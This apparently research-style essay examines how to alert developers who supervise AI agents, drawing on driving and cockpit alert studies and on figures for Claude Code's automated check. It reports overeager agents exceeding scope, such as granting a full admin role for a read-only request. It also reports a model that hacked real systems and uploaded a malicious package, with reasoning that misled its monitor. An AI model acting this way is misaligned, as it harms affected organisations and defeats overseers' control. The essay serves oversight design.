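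In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues tested requests like this on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer saw one of four designs and judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
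| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but with only 20 people per design, the difference could be due to chance. The better requests also took about twice as long to judge as the short description. For a developer with 100 requests a day, the last design would take about 55 minutes instead of 27, so it is practical only for fairly rare requests.

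People approved 86% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, compared with 55% of the unsafe requests in Hossain and colleagues' study when they saw the short description, and 40% of the unrequested actions in Yan's study when they had to approve every action. The requests were different, so we can't compare these figures exactly. One likely reason for the gap is that bad requests were rarer in Anthropic's test. Its testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, whereas half of Hossain and colleagues' requests were unsafe and seven of Yan's 18 actions went too far.

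The testers had coding to do as well as requests to judge, while participants in the other two experiments only judged requests. The testers' situation was closer to that of a developer supervising agents during a working day. It also resembled the monitoring for rare faults that Bainbridge warned about.

### How agents get a person's attention

A developer looking at another window can easily miss an approval request that appears only as text in the agent's window. Software can also show a desktop banner, play a sound, or send a notification to a phone or watch. Phones and watches can vibrate for notifications, so some people who supervise agents may already receive tactile alerts that weren't designed for that purpose. To judge whether a better alert would help, researchers would need to know how long agents wait before someone notices their questions, which approval and interruption rates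 don't measure.

Companies have been trying to reduce approval requests. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans have by default sent actions through an automated check instead of asking the developer. If the check blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the developer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. The code editor Cursor has a similar mode, which interrupts the user at least once in about 7% of chats.

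Vibration is more practical when requests are rare. Few people would tolerate a buzz for every command, but a buzz in one chat out of 14 might be acceptable. People who get so few requests are also more likely to have stopped watching, so each request needs to be more noticeable.

An automated check can also let dangerous commands through without alerting anyone. In Anthropic's test, it missed 116 of 1,053. With the check alone, those commands would have run without an approval request, so no vibration would have alerted the supervisor. Human approval would not have helped much, since the testers refused only six of the 116.

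At least one agent does use vibration deliberately. *DroidRetriever* (Bian, Song and colleagues, 2026) looks up information across the apps on a person's phone. In the paper's example, a woman asks it for the earliest time she can collect an order from a nearby cookie shop, then puts the phone away. When the agent finds that a delivery app needs her to log in, it pauses, sends a notification and makes the phone vibrate. She logs in and taps a button to let it continue.

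DroidRetriever gives the same signal when it detects a payment screen, personal information or a file deletion. This tactile signal is an alert because it prompts the person to take over. To check the system's state, the person has to look at a dashboard that lists the parts of the task and shows which screens the agent has visited.

Bian and colleagues compared DroidRetriever with manual searching and with other AI tools, but not with a version without vibration, so their study does not show whether the vibration was useful. Participants could also check on the agent whenever they liked, so the vibration did not have to draw their attention back from something else.

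In the main comparison, the 22 participants intervened in about a third of DroidRetriever's tasks. Of the interventions they started themselves, 62.5% corrected errors, such as the agent mishandling an unexpected pop-up. The agent had not recognised these errors, so the phone did not vibrate and participants had to notice them on the screen.

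## How far the driving results apply to AI agents

No experiment seems to have compared people supervising AI agents with and without vibration alerts, so the driving results are useful only as far as the two jobs are alike. Remote operators of driverless vehicles have a job that resembles both. They are responsible for a vehicle in traffic, as drivers are, but they work somewhere else and turn to one machine only when it needs help, as developers with several agents do. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) reviews what these operators need to know and why they may struggle to find it out.

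### Driver, remote operator and developer

| | Driver of a Level 3 car | Remote operator | Developer with AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Seconds | Longer if the vehicle has stopped, unless it is blocking traffic | As long as the agent waits, or none if it doesn't |
| State to convey | Road, traffic and the car's limits | The same, plus why the vehicle stopped | Goal, steps taken, files changed, permissions used |
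| Number of systems | One | Several | Often several |
| Where the supervisor is | In the driver's seat | In a control centre, perhaps hundreds of miles away | In another window, in a meeting or out of the office |
| What the response requires | Steering or braking, after a look at the road | Finding out what happened, then advising, redirecting or driving the vehicle | Reading, then approving, refusing or correcting |
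| Whether errors are reversible | A collision is not | A collision is not | Many are, but not a leaked password or a sent e-mail |

A car at 120 km/h covers about 17 metres in half a second, so a slightly faster alert can matter to a driver. Half a second makes no difference to a developer whose agent waits for an answer before acting, but an agent that doesn't wait can delete a folder before the developer has looked up. The simulator experiments typically gave drivers about 7 seconds to take over, and an agent that doesn't wait rarely leaves that much time between asking and acting.

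Cars also have physical states that AI agents lack. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* (Linkov and Vanžura, 2021) recommends testing remote drivers on things that people in the car would feel, such as its speed and the slope of the road. Vibration could restore some of these sensations for a remote driver. An agent editing files produces no such sensations, so a developer supervising it would have to learn what each vibration means.

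Remote operators also start with less knowledge than drivers. Mutzenich and colleagues cite a study in which drivers playing on a tablet in a Level 3 car needed 5 to 8 seconds to take back control. Those drivers had at least been sitting in the car, whereas a remote operator "drops in" on a scene they have never seen. In field trials of semi-autonomous vehicles, operators took about 29 seconds to understand the situation when the vehicle reported that its planned route had failed, and they took 162 seconds when it could not give a cause.

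Vehicles that couldn't report the cause may have been in more confusing situations, so the missing explanation may not account for all of the 133-second difference. But in Zhang and colleagues' model, vibration saved only 0.4 to 0.5 seconds compared with a visual take-over request. For someone who has to work out what happened, a good explanation probably helps far more than a faster signal.

Because developers set the task, they start out knowing more than a remote operator does, but they may know nothing about the agent's last 45 minutes of work. Mutzenich and colleagues suggest showing operators a short video of the moments before the vehicle asked for help. The equivalent for a developer would be two or three lines on what the agent was doing and why it stopped, already on the screen when the developer gets there.

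A person supervising several systems also has more chances to look at the wrong thing. In a robot rescue competition in 2002, an operator turned a robot's camera sideways to examine something, forgot to turn it back and drove the robot into the crowd. A developer with four agents could send one of them an answer meant for another. But one problem can also affect many machines at once. Mutzenich and colleagues note that an operator could give the same instruction to every vehicle held up by an accident. Likewise, if a server failure stops all four agents, the developer needs only one buzz.

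### What should carry over

People feel a vibration the same way whether a car or a coding agent sends it, so the finding that vibration reaches people whose eyes are busy should also apply to a developer who is reading. Vibration may matter even more to a developer who has left the desk and can't see an on-screen banner. Developers also need only a few urgent signals, and people can reliably tell a few apart.

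The largest benefit would probably be less idle time for the agent, which the driving experiments hardly measured. Suppose an agent asks a question two minutes into a developer's 40-minute meeting. Without a signal, it sits idle for 38 minutes. A buzz could recover most of that time if the developer can answer from a phone, and it wouldn't matter whether the developer reacted in two seconds or twenty.

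Most of the driving results are about how quickly people respond, which weakens the case for applying them to supervisors of AI agents. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people took a median of 33 seconds to judge a request in its most informative form, so saving half a second would shorten the job by less than 2%. However developers are alerted to a request, they still have to read its text to understand it. Most agents' questions also have no standard response like the one drivers had to the stationary car in the Munich simulator.

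The driving results on noticing alerts should apply well to people supervising AI agents, but the results on reaction time matter less. The evidence on understanding was limited even for drivers.

### An alert needs a detector

The simulated cars detected every obstacle, but nobody knows in advance where an AI agent will go wrong. Something has to detect that the agent needs attention before a wristband can vibrate. This could be the agent itself, a fixed rule or a second AI model that monitors the agent.

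The agent is best placed to report that an instruction is ambiguous or a password is missing, but it can't report a mistake it hasn't recognised. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people use agents for tasks such as planning a trip. The most frequent error was a mismatch between the actions the agent listed and what it did. In one case, the agent listed selecting 4 July as the start date, but the screenshot showed 9 July. A status cue based on that list would have signalled that there was no problem.

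A fixed rule, such as "alert me before anything changes the production database", is predictable, and an agent's arguments can't override it. But fixed rules don't account for context. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested rules that bar an agent from having permission both to read a database and to send data outside. Without exemptions for departments that needed both, the rules fired seven times and removed a permission the agent should have had in six of them, so a wristband that buzzed each time would have given six false alarms.

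A monitoring model can take context into account. For example, the automated check in Claude Code compares the agent's commands with what the user asked for. Anthropic withholds the agent's messages from the check so they can't lead it to approve a dangerous command. The check has a quick first stage that errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage that rechecks whatever the first flagged.

Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary actions and on 52 real overeager ones, in which an agent had gone too far. The quick stage alone blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the overeager ones. Together, the two stages blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions but missed 17% of the overeager ones, or about nine of the 52. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

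In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up some proposed changes may not have agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a harder test, which placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side. The check missed 81% of the actions that went too far and blocked about 20% of the permitted ones. Anthropic's figures are a better guide to ordinary work, but the harder test suggests that the check is less reliable when permitted and forbidden targets look alike.

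### Deciding when to interrupt

Even with a good detector, someone has to decide which detections justify an interruption. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) surveyed 21 software engineers, nearly all of whom used coding agents at least weekly. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and two preferred it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. The engineers' most common worries were subtle bugs that pass review (13 of 21) and losing their own understanding of the code (12 of 21).

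Hedwig is a coding agent that learns from a developer's past decisions when to ask. It handles each proposed action like this:

1. It checks the action against hard limits that the developer has set, such as a folder the agent must never write to.
2. A statistical model scores the action on 13 features. They include the size of the change, whether it affects security, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions.
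3. The score determines what happens. In the published demonstration, actions above 0.90 went ahead silently. Those between 0.20 and 0.90 went ahead with a line in a summary, and those below 0.20 made Hedwig stop and ask.
4. The developer's answer adjusts the model for next time.

The underlying AI model can also pause for the developer's input when it is uncertain, and Hedwig counts these check-ins separately so the developer can see where interruptions come from. Hedwig doesn't use vibration, but its tiers would suit a wristband that buzzed only for live check-ins. The summary could wait until the developer next looked at the screen.

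Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on 11 changes to a small program, using invented histories for a cautious developer and a permissive one. An AI judge decided that the cautious developer would want to see four of the changes. Hedwig asked about all four and two others. Claude Code was given the same preferences in a text file and asked about only two of the four. For the permissive developer, the judge decided that no check-ins were necessary, but Hedwig still asked four times, while Claude Code never did. The test had one run per condition and no real users, so it demonstrates how Hedwig works but is weak evidence of how well it would work in practice.

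Learning from approvals also risks mistaking fatigue for trust. In this test, Hedwig treated an approval rate of 90% or more as a sign that the developer wanted fewer check-ins. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, so most of them would presumably meet that threshold, including those who had stopped reading the requests. Hedwig also records how carefully developers review changes, which might help it distinguish trust from fatigue.

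Another option is to schedule checks without waiting for a detector. Zhou and colleagues found that people who discovered an error at the end of a task usually confirmed that the result was wrong, found where the agent had made the mistake, corrected it, and waited while the agent redid the rest. Their model uses the time each of these stages takes and the chance of an error at each step to calculate which checkpoints minimise the total expected time.

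One of their test tasks shows why a check can save time. An agent adds items to an online shopping cart in eight steps of 20 seconds, and each step has an 87.5% chance of being right. The chance that all eight are right is 0.875⁸, or about 34%. Suppose the agent makes a mistake at step 2:

- If the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo steps 2 to 8, which takes 7 × 20 = 140 seconds.
- If the user also checks after step 4, it has to redo only steps 2 to 4, which takes 3 × 20 = 60 seconds.

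The extra check saves 80 seconds of repeated work, minus the few seconds it takes. If the mistake comes at step 7, the agent has to redo steps 7 and 8 either way, so the check after step 4 saves only some of the searching.

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedules on 48 people with simulated agents. Checks along the way cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them. As in the example, the benefit depended on where the error was. The checks reduced the time by about 29% for early errors and 2% for errors in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% for late ones.

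A scheduled check could catch mistakes that no detector recognises, and a vibration would be a reasonable way to announce the check. However, the model includes only time spent on the agent's task, so it leaves out the disruption to a developer pulled away from a report. It also treats every error as one the agent can fix by redoing the work. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy. Agents more accurate than the simulated ones would need fewer checks.

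### Failures that trigger no alert

A silent failure is an error that neither the agent nor its monitor detects. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it.

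Mythos 5 had considerable evidence that these systems were real but discounted it, and its written reasoning repeatedly described the environment as simulated. When Anthropic showed the same outputs to separate copies of the model without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to interpret the outputs as coming from real systems. An alert that relied on the agent to report a problem would not have gone off.

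The reasoning also misled a monitor. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring models on the record of the incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, compared with about 50% with the reasoning removed.

This seems to support hiding an agent's reasoning from its monitor, but another incident suggests the monitor should see it. An internal research model eventually identified its target as real and stopped. The monitor did not flag the model's actions, and would probably have caught the incident only because the model wrote about the harm it had caused. Running a monitor both with and without the reasoning, and alerting if either version flags something, might catch more incidents but also raise more false alarms.

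The check in Claude Code would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the research model's. Other monitors, which Anthropic had recently built to stop agents escaping their test environments, reliably caught this behaviour. Detectors are easier to build for kinds of failure that people already know about.

The incidents lasted long enough for someone to step in, since each run took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. One took place in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August because its first search of about 141,000 records missed it. Even the best tactile alert could not have warned a supervisor during those seven months, because nobody had detected the incident.

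Silent failures can also be mundane. Claude Code lets an agent edit files inside the project without a check by the monitoring model, because the developer can review and reverse those changes later. This is a reasonable way to avoid delays, but an agent could rewrite a test for the login page without triggering the check. A rule could alert the developer whenever a test file changes, but agents often have good reasons to change tests.

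Anthropic's second search illustrates the problem with broad rules. It covered about 481 million records and began with a scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million records. Claude reviewed these and found the four known incidents, which consisted of seven runs, and nothing else as serious.

### How many alerts would be real

False alarms pile up when problems are rare, even if the detector is good. Suppose a developer's agents take 200 actions in a day and 2 of them need attention. A detector catches 90% of the actions that need attention and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

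1. It catches 0.90 × 2 = 1.8 of the actions that need attention, on average.
2. It wrongly flags 0.05 × 198 = 9.9 of the others.
3. The developer gets 1.8 + 9.9 = 11.7 alerts, of which 1.8 / 11.7 = 15% are real.

The next table repeats the calculation for a detector with fewer false alarms and for the rates that Anthropic measured.

| Detector | Real alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
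|---|---|---|---|
| 90% caught, 5% false alarms | 1.8 | 9.9 | 15% |
| 90% caught, 0.5% false alarms | 1.8 | 1.0 | 65% |
| Claude Code's check, quick stage only | 1.9 | 16.8 | 10% |
| Claude Code's check, both stages | 1.7 | 0.8 | 68% |

Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth would raise the share of alerts that are real far more than catching the last few problems would. Even if the detector in the first row caught every problem, only 17% of its alerts would be real.

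The share of alerts that are real also depends on how common problems are. If only 2 actions in 2,000 needed attention, the two-stage check would produce about 1.7 real alerts and 8 false ones, so only 17% would be real. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, made the same argument about cars, where collisions are so rare that most warnings will be false even if the system is sensitive and has a low false-alarm rate.

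Agents also differ in how often they cause problems. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested coding agents and the limits set for them, and found that most boundary crossings came from one agent, OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. Even with the same detector, alerts about that agent would more likely be real than alerts about the others. Human review in the same study rejected all 31 of an automated checker's raw findings as false alarms.

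A detector's overall accuracy can hide all this. The detector with 5% false alarms classifies about 95% of the 200 actions correctly, but a detector that never sent an alert would classify about 99% correctly.

False alarms make people less likely to respond when an alert comes, and misses make them less likely to trust that all is well when there is no alert. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, call responding to alerts "compliance" and trusting their absence "reliance". They also cite research by Wickens and Dixon, and by others, which found that people may keep depending on a detector that is right less than about 75% of the time, even when they would do better to ignore it.

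Experiments by Wickens and Colcombe suggest that designers should accept some false alarms. Student pilots did a tracking task while watching for aircraft on a collision course, using an alert that was right 75% of the time. For every 80 aircraft, the alert made 10 misses and 10 false alarms in one experiment, and 4 misses and 16 false alarms in the other. With more false alarms and fewer misses, the pilots complied with the alert less, but they identified conflicts more accurately and did better at tracking. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that misses were more harmful than false alarms.

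However, more than half of the aircraft in these experiments were real conflicts, so 72% of the alerts were real even in the version with more false alarms. With the same detection rates but only 2 problems in 200 actions, about 2% of the alerts would be real. The pilots' tolerance for false alarms is therefore weak evidence of how a developer would respond to 93 of them a day.

An alert could buzz more gently when the problem is less certain. Wickens and Colcombe tested a similar idea by adding a middle alert level that meant "possible conflict", and found no overall benefit. In their first experiment, the middle level sped up responses when the tracking task was easy but slowed them when it was hard, so it might also slow busy supervisors.

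People may not immediately trust better detectors either. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people rely on automation more as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement warrants. If a wristband gives many false alarms at first, supervisors could continue to distrust it even after a software update makes it more accurate.

It would therefore be sensible not to send doubtful detections to the wristband. In Claude Code, for example, a false alarm usually just makes the agent retry, without interrupting anyone. A wristband would need to buzz only if the agent couldn't find another way to continue. But the developer may then never learn that the agent tried something dangerous, and so may trust it too much.

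### An agent that exceeds its scope

In a case Anthropic describes from its own offices, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. The automated check detected the mismatch and blocked the action. Suppose a developer had made this request for an accountant and then gone into a meeting, wearing a wristband that buzzes when an agent needs a decision.

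| Stage | What should happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The monitor compares the role with the request and flags it | It takes the request for billing access as consent to the wider role |
| Choice to alert | The system calls the developer | The agent tries a narrower role, and the developer never hears about the first attempt |
| Vibration | The developer feels the buzz and recognises it | The band is on the desk, or the developer expects another false alarm |
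| Perceiving (level 1) | The developer opens the right window and sees which role the agent chose | The request says only "set up billing access" |
| Understanding (level 2) | The developer realises that the role allows much more than reading bills | The role's name means nothing to the developer |
| Anticipating (level 3) | The developer expects that anyone who got into the accountant's login could delete the company's servers | The developer thinks only of the accountant, who needs the bills today |
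| Decision | The developer refuses and asks for a read-only role | The developer approves it to get back to the meeting |

A better vibration would improve only one of the seven stages. How much that matters depends on what the agent does in the meantime.

If the system holds the command until the developer answers, a missed buzz causes delay but no harm. Suppose the monitor misses 17% of such commands and the developer approves 24% of the ones it flags, the approval rate for the best request design in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. The administrator role would then be granted 17% + (83% × 24%) = 37% of the time. A more accurate monitor or a clearer request would lower that figure, but a stronger vibration would not.

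If the command goes ahead unless the developer stops it within a minute, the vibration matters much more. Suppose that during the meeting the developer would notice 20% of banners in time but 90% of vibrations (both figures are invented). The developer would then stop 83% × 20% × 76% = 13% of such commands with the banner and 57% with the vibration. Holding the command would stop 63% even if the developer answered every alert. A monitor that can trigger a warning can usually also make the agent wait, so holding the command first and using the vibration to shorten the wait is safer.
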